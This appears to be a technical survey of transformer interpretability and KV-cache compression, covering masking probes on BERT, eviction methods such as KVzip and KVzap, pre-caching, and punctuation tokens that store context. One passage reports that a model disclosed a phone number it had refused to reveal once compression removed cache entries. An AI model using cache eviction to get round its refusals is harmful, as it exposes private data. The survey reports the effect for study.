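The score is perfect in large part because of the task, where even a very simple predictor can distinguish the states of queried digits from the rest. More importantly, the weight that the explanation assigns to a state doesn't depend on the other digits in the sequence, so a single vector contains everything the predictor needs.

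### Fitting the probe to one example

Without amortisation, the state-mask probe was fitted to each review separately and masked every hidden state in BERT's sentiment classifier, because a baseline learned for one review can produce that review's output by itself. For example, if the same learned vector replaces the hidden states at all positions after layer 6, training can adjust its 768 entries until the output matches the original. A baseline shared by all reviews can't do this, because replacing every state would give positive and negative reviews the same output.

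When De Cao and colleagues removed the learned baseline as well, the scores showed no meaningful pattern. They conclude that the method needs both a learned baseline and training on many examples. Their evidence is heat maps rather than measurements, but the first result is what one would expect from the argument above.

### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose two positions hold identical vectors containing a fact that the output depends on, and the layers above need only one of them. Either vector can be removed without losing the fact, but not both.

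A predictor that takes in one vector at a time must give both the same probability $p$ of being kept. If training charges 1 for every state kept and $\lambda$ whenever both are gone, the expected cost is

$$2p + \lambda(1-p)^2$$

which for $\lambda > 1$ is lowest at $p = 1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, each copy has a 90% chance of being kept, at a total cost of 1.9. Keeping exactly one copy would cost 1, but no function of a single vector can arrange that, because it would have to give different outputs for the same input.

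Each copy therefore gets a score of 0.9, even though overwriting either one alone changes nothing and its usefulness is zero. If the same vector occurs only once in another text, its usefulness is high, but its score is still 0.9. When we measure usefulness by overwriting one state, the result depends on what the other states in the layer contain, so we can predict it from that state alone only to the extent that the state contains information about the others.

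Attention can supply some of this information. In a left-to-right model, the state at the second copy may contain information that the fact has already occurred, so a predictor could learn to drop repetitions. The state at the first copy can't contain anything about the second, because attention at that position covers only earlier ones. In BERT, the state at each copy can reflect the presence of the other, but a predictor that drops every such state would drop both copies.

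### Deleting entries from a language model's cache

Predicting which stored vectors will be useful is a practical problem in current language models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, calculate that the key-value cache of Qwen2.5-14B takes up about 33 GB for a text of 120,000 tokens, more than the 28 GB of the model's parameters. Engineers therefore delete, or evict, some entries.

Eviction is a narrower intervention than overwriting a hidden state. It removes one position's key and value in one layer, often for only some of the attention heads. It also needs no baseline, because the softmax simply divides the attention among the remaining entries. This makes the immediate effect easy to calculate. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight on entry $i$, $v_i$ its value and $o$ the head's output. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, give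 the change from deleting the entry as

$$o - o_{-i} = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

An entry therefore matters only if it receives attention and its value differs from the output. For example, three entries with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 3, 2 and 6 give an output of 3. Deleting the first entry leaves the output at 3, although that entry received most of the attention. Deleting the second changes the output by 0.43, and deleting the third changes it by 0.33.

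Attention weights and deletion effects also differ for duplicate entries. Suppose two identical entries have a weight of 0.4 and a value of 1 each, and the remaining weight of 0.2 falls on an entry with value 0. The output is 0.8. Deleting one copy lowers it to 0.67, and deleting both lowers it to 0. Selecting entries by attention tends to keep both copies, while selecting them by the effect of single deletions may drop both.

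These formulas concern one query, but eviction removes an entry for all later queries, which are unknown at that point. Many methods use the attention from the last tokens of the prompt as a substitute. Bilal and colleagues instead have the model write short continuations, whose queries they use to score the entries before discarding the continuations. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, Mistral-7B averaged 42.51 with its full cache. With a budget of 128 entries, it averaged 35.87 when the queries came from the prompt, 39.81 when they came from one sampled continuation, and about 40.3 with several. Replacing attention with the deletion formula added little, so in these experiments using the right queries mattered much more than measuring the effect on the output precisely.

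### KVzip: scoring entries by repeating the text

Kim and colleagues want a cache that works for any later question about a text. They reason that a cache is complete if the model can reconstruct the text from it. After the model has processed the text, they add the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the text itself, and run the model over this addition. The score of an entry is the most attention it receives from any position $j$ in the repetition:

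$$s_i = \max_{j\,\in\,\text{repetition}} a_{ji}$$

KVzip then deletes the entries with the lowest scores. In the examples that Kim and colleagues plot, entries that received much attention during question answering, summarising or reasoning usually received much attention during repetition too. Answering two different questions about the same text often relied on different entries, so a cache trimmed for one question works badly for the next. Across twelve datasets, KVzip could generally remove up to 70% of the cache with little loss, while methods that rely on attention during the first reading sometimes lost accuracy after removing 10%.

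Repeating the text doesn't test everything a cache entry may do. In one example, the text contained a person's phone number. LLaMA3.1-8B refused to reveal it with the full cache, but gave the number after KVzip had reduced the cache to 40% of its size. The deleted entries evidently mattered for the refusal but not for repeating the text. An entry's usefulness depends on the output, so a score computed for one kind of output can miss entries needed for another.

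### KVzap: predicting the score from a hidden state

KVzip roughly doubles the compute needed to process a text, and it can't be used while the model is writing. Jégou and Jeblick (2026), in *KVzap*, replace the repetition with a prediction. They first adjust the score for the size of what each entry adds to the hidden state at position $j$, a measure of importance taken from *Expected Attention* (2025):

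$$s_i^+ = \max_{j\,\in\,\text{repetition}} a_{ji}\,\frac{\lVert W_O v_i\rVert}{\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that converts a head's output into an addition to the hidden state. This is closer to the effect on the output than attention alone, but it still ignores whether the value differs from what the other entries supply. In the example with three entries, with $W_O$ set to 1, the first entry would get the highest score even though its deletion changes nothing.

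In each layer, a small model then takes the hidden state at one position and predicts the logarithm of $s^+$ for each of the eight key-value heads. Jégou and Jeblick tried a linear model and a two-layer network, and trained both on 1.2 million examples per head. On new examples, the squared correlation ($R^2$) between predicted and actual scores was between 0.63 and 0.77.

| Model | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, two layers | Average share of cache removed |
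|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.671 | 0.711 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.743 | 0.772 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.629 | 0.668 | 63% |

The last column is for the setting that Jégou and Jeblick judged best for each model. Accuracy hardly changed at these settings. On RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning in long texts, Qwen3-8B scored 95.32 with the full cache and 95.09 with 74% of it removed. *Fast KVzip* (2026) takes a very similar approach, training a gate in each layer to predict KVzip's scores from hidden states.

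KVzap relates to KVzip much as De Cao and colleagues' probe relates to erasure. In both cases, a predictor without access to later computation approximates a compute-intensive procedure that observes it. The high correlations show that a hidden state contains a good deal of evidence about how much attention its entry will later receive. Part of this evidence comes from context, since predictions were worse in the first layer, where the predictor has only the token's embedding. Predictions were also worse from keys and values than from the full hidden state.

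KVzap also shows that a hidden state lacks information about how recent its token is. The method always keeps the 128 most recent tokens, whatever their scores. Without this rule, accuracy on a code completion task fell from 62.51% to 28.37%. Jégou and Jeblick explain that the hidden states do not explicitly encode position. Even if they did, how recent a token is depends on how much text has followed it, and a vector computed before that text cannot contain this information.

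On Llama, the linear predictor had a lower $R^2$ than the two-layer one but preserved accuracy on RULER better, so imitating the scores more closely does not guarantee better choices. The linear predictor even did better than the scores it imitates. KVzap and the state-mask probe therefore provide different kinds of evidence. De Cao and colleagues train the probe on the change in the model's output, whereas Jégou and Jeblick train KVzap on a score derived from attention and check the output afterwards.

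### KV Policy: learning a ranking

*Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (Moschella, Manduchi and Sener, 2026) describes a predictor that uses even less information. The predictor, KV Policy, scores each cache entry using only its key, value and position, with a separate small network for each key-value head. It ranks the entries by score, and a cache with room for $b$ entries keeps the first $b$.

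The training signal comes from recorded texts. Let $u_i$ be the total attention that entry $i$ receives from later tokens in the recording, and $\sigma_r$ the entry that the policy puts at rank $r$. For each budget, the cost is the later attention to the entries that would be missing. Adding this up over all budgets gives

$$C(\sigma) = \sum_{b=0}^{n-1}\ \sum_{r=b+1}^{n} u_{\sigma_r} = \sum_{r=1}^{n} r\,u_{\sigma_r}$$

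because the entry at rank $r$ is missing at the $r$ budgets from 0 to $r-1$. The reward is $-C(\sigma)/C(\sigma^*)$, where $\sigma^*$ is the best ranking, so a perfect policy gets $-1$. If three entries receive 6, 3 and 1 units of attention, the best ranking costs $6 + 6 + 3 = 15$. Swapping the first two raises the cost to 18 and lowers the reward to $-1.2$.

The policy learns by reinforcement learning. It samples several random rankings according to its current scores and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Moschella and colleagues found that predicting each $u_i$ directly worked less well, although it seems simpler. A few attention sinks, positions that receive much attention but contribute little content, dominated the training error, and the network learned little about the order of the other entries.

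On RULER, with Qwen2.5-7B, KV Policy was more accurate than all its competitors at most cache sizes, including methods that use the attention from the final question, which KV Policy does not. It was trained on texts of about 4,500 tokens but kept its lead on texts of 128,000. On dialogues, it predicted the next token better than the other methods without access to attention, except for one at the smallest cache sizes.

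The reward adds up each entry's later attention separately, so it credits both of two copies even when either would be enough. If each copy receives 4 units of later attention in the recording and an unrelated entry receives 3, the best ranking by this reward puts both copies first. A cache with room for two entries then drops the unrelated one, although one copy could have served for both. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that later attention is only a proxy for task success.

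Some methods compare entries with each other to avoid this. *R-KV* (2025) computes an importance score $I_i$ and a redundancy score $R_i$ for each entry and ranks entries by

$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda)R_i$$

A redundancy penalty that applies equally to two copies of an entry can remove both. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) selects entries one at a time and includes in each entry's score a penalty for similarity to those already selected, so keeping the first copy makes the second less likely to be kept. An entry's score therefore no longer depends on that entry alone.

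### How much one vector can reveal

Not every attempt at such predictions has worked. Steele (2026), in *On the Limits of Learned Importance Scoring for KV Cache Compression*, trained a predictor on keys, the sizes of values, position and recent attention. With half the cache removed, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.91 with this predictor, 8.89 with random choices and 8.85 with a rule that keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Steele suspects the problem is circular, because which entries matter depends on future queries, which depend on what the model writes, which in turn depends on which entries remain.

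This result deserves less weight than KVzap's. It comes from one predictor on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and all the methods performed so similarly that the test could hardly distinguish good predictors from bad ones. The targets also differ. Steele's predictor estimated attention over the next 1 to 64 tokens, which varies with how the text continues. KVzip's scores come from repeating the text, so they depend much less on how it continues.

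Delaying the prediction can make it easier. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *KVpop*, distinguish stateless scorers, which use only an entry's own key and value, from stateful ones, which also have a memory of other entries. Since the cache keeps a window of recent tokens anyway, a stateful scorer can wait to score a token until it is about to leave that window. By then, the scorer's memory also contains what came after the token. In the case of two copies, this memory could show that a second copy has appeared, which the first copy's own vector cannot show.

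### Useful later by design or by accident

In a left-to-right model, a hidden state contributes to predicting the next token at its own position and, through the cache, to predictions at later positions. KVzap's success shows that this later use is partly predictable, but doesn't explain why the state contains useful information. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under pre-caching, training makes the model compute information that is irrelevant to the current prediction but helps later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best serves the current prediction also happens to help later ones.

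Wu and colleagues separate them with myopic training. In ordinary training, an error at a later position also changes how the model computes earlier hidden states. Myopic training blocks this effect, so the model learns to compute each state only for the prediction at its own position, though later positions can still use it. The loss in performance measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

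The first experiment used a task that rewards computing values in advance. Each position contains a random number $x_n$. The model must usually output that number, but with probability $p$ it must instead output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. A small model struggles to compute all ten sines at once, but it can easily add them if each position has already computed its own. At $p = 0.01$, the sine at a given position goes unused about 90% of the time. A normally trained two-layer transformer still computed it, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and about 1.26 for always answering zero.

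Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 and measured their loss, where lower is better.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions improves the loss by 2.05, and myopic training loses only 0.12 of that improvement, about 6%. In another test, a model trained only for the present prediction could use earlier states from a normally trained model. Its loss was 3.26, so normal training makes the present prediction only slightly worse for the sake of later ones. These results support the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. But in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size.

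Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature that some positions need, it will also compute that feature at the others. They trained a model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and examined squares that made no difference to the next legal move. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the others. The training signal from the immediate prediction had no clear effect on these representations, but the signals from later positions and from shared weights both did.

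Pre-caching mattered more in their language experiment than in the one by Wu and colleagues. For tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. So size alone does not determine how much a model depends on pre-caching, although the two experiments also differ in their texts and training. Grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun, was about equally easy to extract under both kinds of training. The models evidently learn it to predict the next token, and any later use is a by-product.

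For Gemma 2 2B, a model they could not retrain, Rofin and colleagues compared present and later use directly. They removed one feature, meaning one direction in the hidden state, at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature matters mainly for tokens after the next one. Features related to code and other formal structure were especially common at both extremes of $Q$. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state. If the model computed this information specifically to help predict later tokens, the map should rely mostly on features with a high $Q$. It relied more on features with a low $Q$. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for this ability, which holds that features that help predict the next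 token also happen to carry information about the tokens after it.

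## What the two probes found in BERT

In 2020, De Cao and colleagues applied both probes to two BERT models. The smaller has 12 layers and classifies film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank on a scale from very negative to very positive. The larger has 24 layers and answers SQuAD questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a paragraph. The input-mask probe tests which tokens a model's prediction depends on, and the state-mask probe tests which hidden states it depends on.

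### Sentiment: how much the probes can remove

Training limits only the average change in the output, so De Cao and colleagues checked whether the sentiment classifier still worked after masking. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall.

| What the probe masks | Share masked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 37.9% |
| Input tokens | 46.3% | 38.3% |
| Hidden states | 67.6% | 38.9% |

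The increases are too small to mean much, so masking left performance about the same. Individual predictions may still have changed. This classifier is often wrong, so masking could correct some of its errors and introduce others without changing its F1.

The probes can remove more hidden states than input tokens, perhaps because attention has already copied a state's information to other positions.

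When De Cao and colleagues trained the probes five times with different random seeds, the scores, which lie between 0 and 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.05 for tokens and 0.03 for states. The patterns below are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one training run, although a method can be consistently wrong.

### Sentiment: which words and which positions

De Cao and colleagues also measured the average number of layers for which each probe keeps a token or a state, and grouped the results by part of speech. Including the two special tokens, there are 17 categories. The table shows the ranks of eight of them, where 1 is the category kept longest.

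| Category | Rank as input token | Rank as hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1 | 3 |
| Nouns | 3 | 7 |
| Prepositions | 4 | 10 |
| Adverbs | 6 | 4 |
| Interjections | 9 | 5 |
| Determiners | 13 | 17 |
| [SEP] | 16 | 1 |
| [CLS] | 17 | 2 |

The five lowest input categories are determiners, pronouns, punctuation, [SEP] and [CLS], and the classifier doesn't need any of them across the whole validation set. They make up 6 of the 11 tokens (55%) in one of the paper's examples, "A fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie." Much of the 46.3% in the first table probably consists of such tokens, which one could have identified from a fixed list without reading the review.

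The probe also keeps strongly positive or negative words, as labelled by people, for more layers than neutral ones. This finding about input relevance suggests that the classifier relies on roughly the same words as people do. De Cao and colleagues present it as evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

The two special tokens rank at the bottom as inputs and at the top as hidden states. [CLS] ranks high as a hidden state because the classifier computes the label from the final hidden state at that position. De Cao and colleagues explain the low input ranks by saying that BERT can infer the special tokens in other layers. But the experiment shows only that the prediction does not need their embeddings. BERT may reconstruct the missing tokens or make the prediction without them.

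The rank of [SEP] has no such architectural explanation, since the classifier never uses that token's final state. De Cao and colleagues hypothesise that BERT uses the position to aggregate information from the sentence through attention. The two rankings fit this hypothesis, as does the finding that in the top layers the probe can drop almost every state except those at the two special tokens. But masking shows only that the layers above need the vector at [SEP]. It does not show what the vector contains or whether those layers need it for its content.

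The separator token, [SEP], does not matter for sentiment, but a researcher who used only the state-mask probe would naturally have concluded that it does. One who used only the input-mask probe would have grouped [SEP] with the commas and not investigated it further.

After layer 12, only the hidden state at [CLS] can affect the label, so a sound method must give it the highest score. The state-mask probe did so for 99% of the validation set, compared with 71% for the noise-based method of Schulz and colleagues.

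Below the top layer, the correct answer isn't known, and the paper compares the methods using heat maps for the review about the enjoyable movie. Raw attention highlights little except the first and last positions. Two noise-based methods give slightly higher scores to the states at "highly" and "enjoyable", and integrated gradients show no clear pattern. The heat maps show how the methods differ, but not which of them is right.

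### Question answering: which words the answer depends on

For question answering, BERT computes two scores from the final hidden state at every position, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. All the final states can therefore affect the output, unlike in the sentiment classifier.

One example, which Feng and colleagues also used, is the question of where the Broncos practised. In the paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Exact erasure discards even the question and keeps little more than the answer. This is hindsight bias again, because the model can select nothing else when its input is only "Stanford University".

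The input-mask probe keeps much more. Averaged over the layers, it favours the words of the question, the verb for practising in both sentences, and all the names that could be answers. The Santa Clara Marriott is a plausible candidate because it is a place and is associated with the right team, and the probe discards it only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers. At that depth, a small network can predict from the model's states that removing the hotel's name won't change the answer. De Cao and colleagues describe this as the point where the model "realizes" that the hotel is irrelevant to the question. The probe's scores fall somewhat with depth by construction, so the exact layer in a single example means little.

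This finding concerns both input relevance and whether it can be detected from the model's own states. The state-mask probe alone could not have produced it. That probe might show that the states at "Santa Clara Marriott" are unnecessary at some layer, but this could be because attention had already copied the name elsewhere.

On average across the validation set, the probe drops conjunctions at the embedding layer and prepositions after the first layer. It usually keeps proper nouns until after layer 14. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can easily fill in a missing preposition because it learned to fill in hidden words in pretraining. Nouns and proper nouns are harder to replace and account for 84% of the answers in SQuAD. The probe also keeps question tokens longer than paragraph tokens.

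The probe keeps punctuation longer than any other part of speech, usually until after layer 17, and also keeps separator tokens until late layers. Both were unnecessary in the sentiment classifier. De Cao and colleagues explain that punctuation marks sentence boundaries, which help in finding an answer but not in judging a review's tone. The separator also marks the boundary between question and paragraph. That can't fully explain why the probe keeps it, because every other token's embedding already includes a vector indicating whether the token belongs to the question or the paragraph. Still, the result shows that the separator's irrelevance as an input is specific to the sentiment task.

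### Question answering: where the information is

Throughout the validation set, the state-mask probe keeps the states at the separators in every layer except the last. The exception makes sense because after the last layer a state can affect only the scores for its own position, and a separator is never part of the answer. So in this model the separators matter both as tokens and as states. Studying question answering alone would give little reason to distinguish the relevance of a token from the usefulness of its hidden states.

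Common words such as "the" are unimportant as inputs, but the hidden-state probe drops fewer of their states after layers 2 and 3 than at the embedding layer or after layer 1, which the input-mask probe alone would not show. De Cao and colleagues connect this with earlier research which found that frequent words accumulate information about their context.

The share of removable states grows gradually after layer 3, exceeds half after layer 9, and rises steeply at layers 13 and 14. De Cao and colleagues suggest that by then a few states contain enough information for the answer, so the others are unnecessary.

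The input-mask probe shows a similar rise at the same depth. By then, the model's states seem to show which words don't matter, and the layers above no longer need the states at most positions. Drawing both conclusions takes both probes, because if only states became removable, their information might have moved to other positions while the words it came from still mattered. The layers above might also still use the states at removable tokens' positions if the input-mask result were the only one.

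Some information about the outcome is available much earlier. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) trained probes on the hidden states of BERT models for question answering and found that prediction errors can be recognised even in early layers. This is compatible with the late rejection of the hotel, because a hidden state can indicate that the model will make a mistake without indicating which candidates are safe to remove. The paper also found that BERT processes text in phases that resemble the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline. This supports the general idea that layers divide the work, but not the specific boundary at layers 13 and 14.

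### What the probe keeps when the model is wrong

Even in high layers, where the input-mask probe masks more than 95% of tokens, the tokens of the predicted answer almost always have a score above 90%. When the prediction is wrong, the probe still keeps the correct answer's tokens about 60% of the time. The hidden states at those positions also remain active in the top layers. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct answer remains a plausible option for the model.

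This reading is reasonable because the probe is trained to preserve the model's whole probability distribution, not only its first choice. Suppose the model gives 60% to the Santa Clara Marriott and 35% to Stanford University. Masking "Stanford University" would shift that 35% elsewhere and noticeably change the output, so the training objective favors keeping both names.

But the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A wrong answer can overlap with the correct one, for example when the model marks one word too many, and the probe would keep the shared words because they belong to the chosen answer. It would also help to know how often the probe keeps names in the paragraph that are neither chosen nor correct. If that were also about 60%, the figure would show nothing special about the correct answer.

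The token result shows that the output still depends on the words of the correct answer, but not how their information reaches the output. The state result adds that the layers above still use the vectors at those words' positions, so the model has not merely copied the information to other positions.

### Vision transformers

Nalmpantis and colleagues adapted only the input-mask probe to images, so their work doesn't test the findings about hidden states. Their results resemble those for question answering in one respect. On ImageNet, a set of photographs that often show several objects, they expected the probe to keep every prominent object because it must preserve the probabilities of all labels. The heat maps they present show this. The probe also sometimes left out smooth parts of the main object while keeping a secondary one, such as a horse's rider. As with BERT, nobody knows the true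 explanation for the model's predictions on these photographs.

Their training was less reliable than the small standard deviations reported for BERT might suggest. Even with the best settings they could find, some random initialisations failed to converge. They attribute these failures to the first few epochs, when a mask that changes the output too much can make the penalty weight $\lambda$ overcompensate and disrupt training. Their probe worked when it began by masking about 30% of each image. When it began with much more, it ended up masking the whole image, and when it began with too little, it masked nothing. De Cao and colleagues started with nearly intact inputs and report no such failures, so stability seems to depend on the model and the settings and needs to be checked each time.

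### Models trained to drop their own states

More evidence about hidden states comes from attempts to make BERT faster. Guan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transkimmer*, add a small network before each layer that takes each hidden state and decides whether the layer needs it. A state that fails goes directly to the final output, and later layers can no longer draw on it. The training objective adds the average share of states kept per layer to the ordinary error on the task:

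$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\text{states kept at layer } l}{\text{number of positions}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. On a version of the Stanford sentiment data, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.3% while computation fell by a factor of 1.58.

In the sentiment example that Guan and colleagues show, the model discards articles and apostrophes first and keeps a few key words for longer. Only [CLS] passes through every layer, although the state at [SEP] ranked first in the experiment of De Cao and colleagues. In a SQuAD example with the question "In what country is Normandy located?", the answer, "France", passes through every layer, and the model keeps the informative words of the question. This agrees with the findings of De Cao and colleagues for question answering.

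The disagreement about [SEP] probably arises because De Cao and colleagues left BERT unchanged, whereas Transkimmer trains BERT together with the small networks, so BERT can learn to put the information somewhere else. Transkimmer also removes a position permanently, while the state-mask probe overwrites it at one layer and the layers above can refill it. If the example is typical, a normally fine-tuned BERT cannot do without the [SEP] state, but a transformer can learn to classify sentiment without keeping that state to the last layer.

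The number of states a model can do without also varies greatly between tasks, so the percentages for sentiment and SQuAD may not hold for other tasks. Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022), in *AdapLeR*, used a similar design on eight classification tasks. For sentiment, their model needed 1.49 times less computation than ordinary BERT and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. For classifying news by topic, it needed 17.1 times less and lost 1.9 points. They point out that a single word such as "soccer" may be enough to identify a topic.

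AdapLeR chooses which hidden states to keep by estimating input relevance. Modarressi and colleagues first compute gradient times input for every token's embedding, and then train a small network at each layer to predict these scores from the hidden states. This works well for most words, and in one review the highest scores gradually concentrate on the adjective "pedestrian". But the method fails for [CLS], whose embedding contains nothing about the review and so gets a low score, even though the classifier depends on the state that BERT builds at that position. Modarressi and colleagues therefore raise the target score of [CLS] by a learned factor and never let the model drop it, but they make no such exception for [SEP].

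## Positions where token and hidden state get opposite answers

BERT's sentiment classifier can do without the separator token but not without the hidden states at its position. This is possible because of context mixing, the blending of information from other positions into a hidden state by attention. Brunner and colleagues measured its extent in the smaller BERT. They calculated how strongly the state at position $j$ after layer $l$ responds to small changes in each token's embedding $x_i$, and turned the responses into shares:

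$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)}/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^{(l)}/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

Across 408 short texts, a token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token only about 1.7%. A position's own token always contributed the most in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

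Despite this mixing, a state's original token can usually still be identified. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to embeddings and then picked the nearest embedding in the same text. For the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. This is compatible with the mixing because a small share from the original token can be enough to single it out among about 58 tokens. Choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary would be a harder test.

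Some hidden states lose information about their own token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses probes on Llama-2-7b to recover the current and preceding tokens from a hidden state. The probes do much worse at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", than at other tokens. The paper takes this loss as a sign that the model treats the name as a single unit.

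It takes an intervention to show whether the layers above use a hidden state. A token's share of that state doesn't show this, and neither does being able to recover the token from it.

### The four combinations

The comparison is cleanest when the replacement token and the replacement hidden state come from the same matched prompt. The token is relevant if replacing it changes the answer, and the hidden state is useful if replacing it does. When both prompts have the same token at a position, that token's relevance in this comparison is exactly zero, but the hidden states there can still differ.

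| | State useful | State not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Token relevant | "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?", in lower layers | "Italy" in the same question, in the top third of the layers |
| Token irrelevant | The comma after "John hates parties" | 41 of the 53 token positions tested in a run of dots, for one of the two numbers in an addition problem |

The two entries for "Italy" concern a single layer at a time. The experiments with commas and dots replaced vectors in all layers at once, so they do not show at what depth the states are useful.

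### Commas and full stops

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested whether the language model Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment at punctuation marks. In a typical prompt, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "John feels very", and the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "nervous" to "excited". They then used activation patching to replace value vectors, the part of each position's state that attention passes on, with those from a prompt with the preferences reversed.

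They also kept all attention weights at their values from the original run. Otherwise, attention could have shifted away from the altered commas, and the experiment would have understated the commas' contribution.

Replacing the values for the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the model's preference by 75%. Replacing only the values before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only those at the two commas reduced it by 37%. The values at the commas therefore accounted for about as much of the preference as the values at all the words before them, although the commas were the same in both prompts.

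Punctuation became more important as more text followed it. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycle rides after each preference in a version with full stops. Without the extra text, replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the preceding words. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

They found a similar effect in film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Replacing the activations at every comma with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19%. Removing only the direction that represents sentiment, again only at commas, lowered it by 18%, so the commas evidently contributed mostly sentiment to this task. Removing that direction at every token lowered accuracy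 by 38%. Any disturbance could only lower accuracy from 100%, but removing random directions at every token changed it by less than 1%.

Other models rely on punctuation less. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to judge statements as true, false or unknown from a few facts and rules. Working on one layer's output at a time, they set the hidden states at all full stops and question marks to zero to test whether these punctuation states were necessary, and set all other states to zero to test whether the punctuation states were sufficient. The punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of the 24 layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and none of Gemma's layers.

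The question mark's position may explain the GPT-2 result. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. It is also the last token in their example prompt, and a left-to-right model normally computes its output at the last position. If their classifier does the same, its upper layers would depend on that position whatever token it held.

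Their experiment on full stops is more informative. In a prompt that began "Dave is nice.", they replaced the state at that sentence's full stop with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another prompt, and asked, "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as though its prompt had included "Ben is purple", the new state must have carried that information. In GPT-2, this worked best at layer 4. By that layer, swapping the states at the sentence's words had lost most of its effect. In the DeepSeek model, the success rate was just above 20% in the first layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%.

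Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the sentence to its full stop in the first four layers. The timing supports this for GPT-2 and DeepSeek, but in Gemma, swapping the state at the full stop had a negligible effect. Fine-tuning on many prompts of the same form may also have taught the models to use full stops this way.

### Identical dots with different contents

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied positions whose tokens have no content in *Reading Between the Dots*. They gave DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) prompts containing a question and a run of dots. Some questions asked for the sum of a fact and a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. They paired prompts that had the same number but different facts, then copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the target), leaving the rest of the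 target unchanged.

The transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among the target's possible outputs, and in 13% of pairs the model then gave the donor's answer. The vectors computed at the dots contained the information that changed the answer, but comparing the prompts token by token would give every dot a relevance of zero, because the dots are the same in both prompts.

Brauer and colleagues repeated the transplant with a number that the model had to calculate from the prompt rather than recall. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs but matched the donor's in only 6.4%, so most of the changes produced some other wrong answer. Part of the effect is therefore damage, but damage alone would probably not raise one specific answer by more than 200 places.

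A third experiment used questions that ask for the sum of two facts. When the prompts differed only in the first fact, transplanting all the dots raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 dots where the first number was easiest to decode raised it by 65 places, or 93% of the full effect. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. So identical dots can have very different hidden states.

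These 41 positions belong in the table's last cell only for the first number. The second number was decodable at other positions, and transplanting the hidden states at 16 of those recovered 85% of the effect for that number. A state's usefulness therefore depends on which part of the output is being explained.

### Context that can be recovered but may not be needed

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, also conclude that models store context at minor tokens, but their two experiments measure other things. In one of them, they combine the hidden states at position $i$ from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and train a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The context score is the reconstruction error:

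$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

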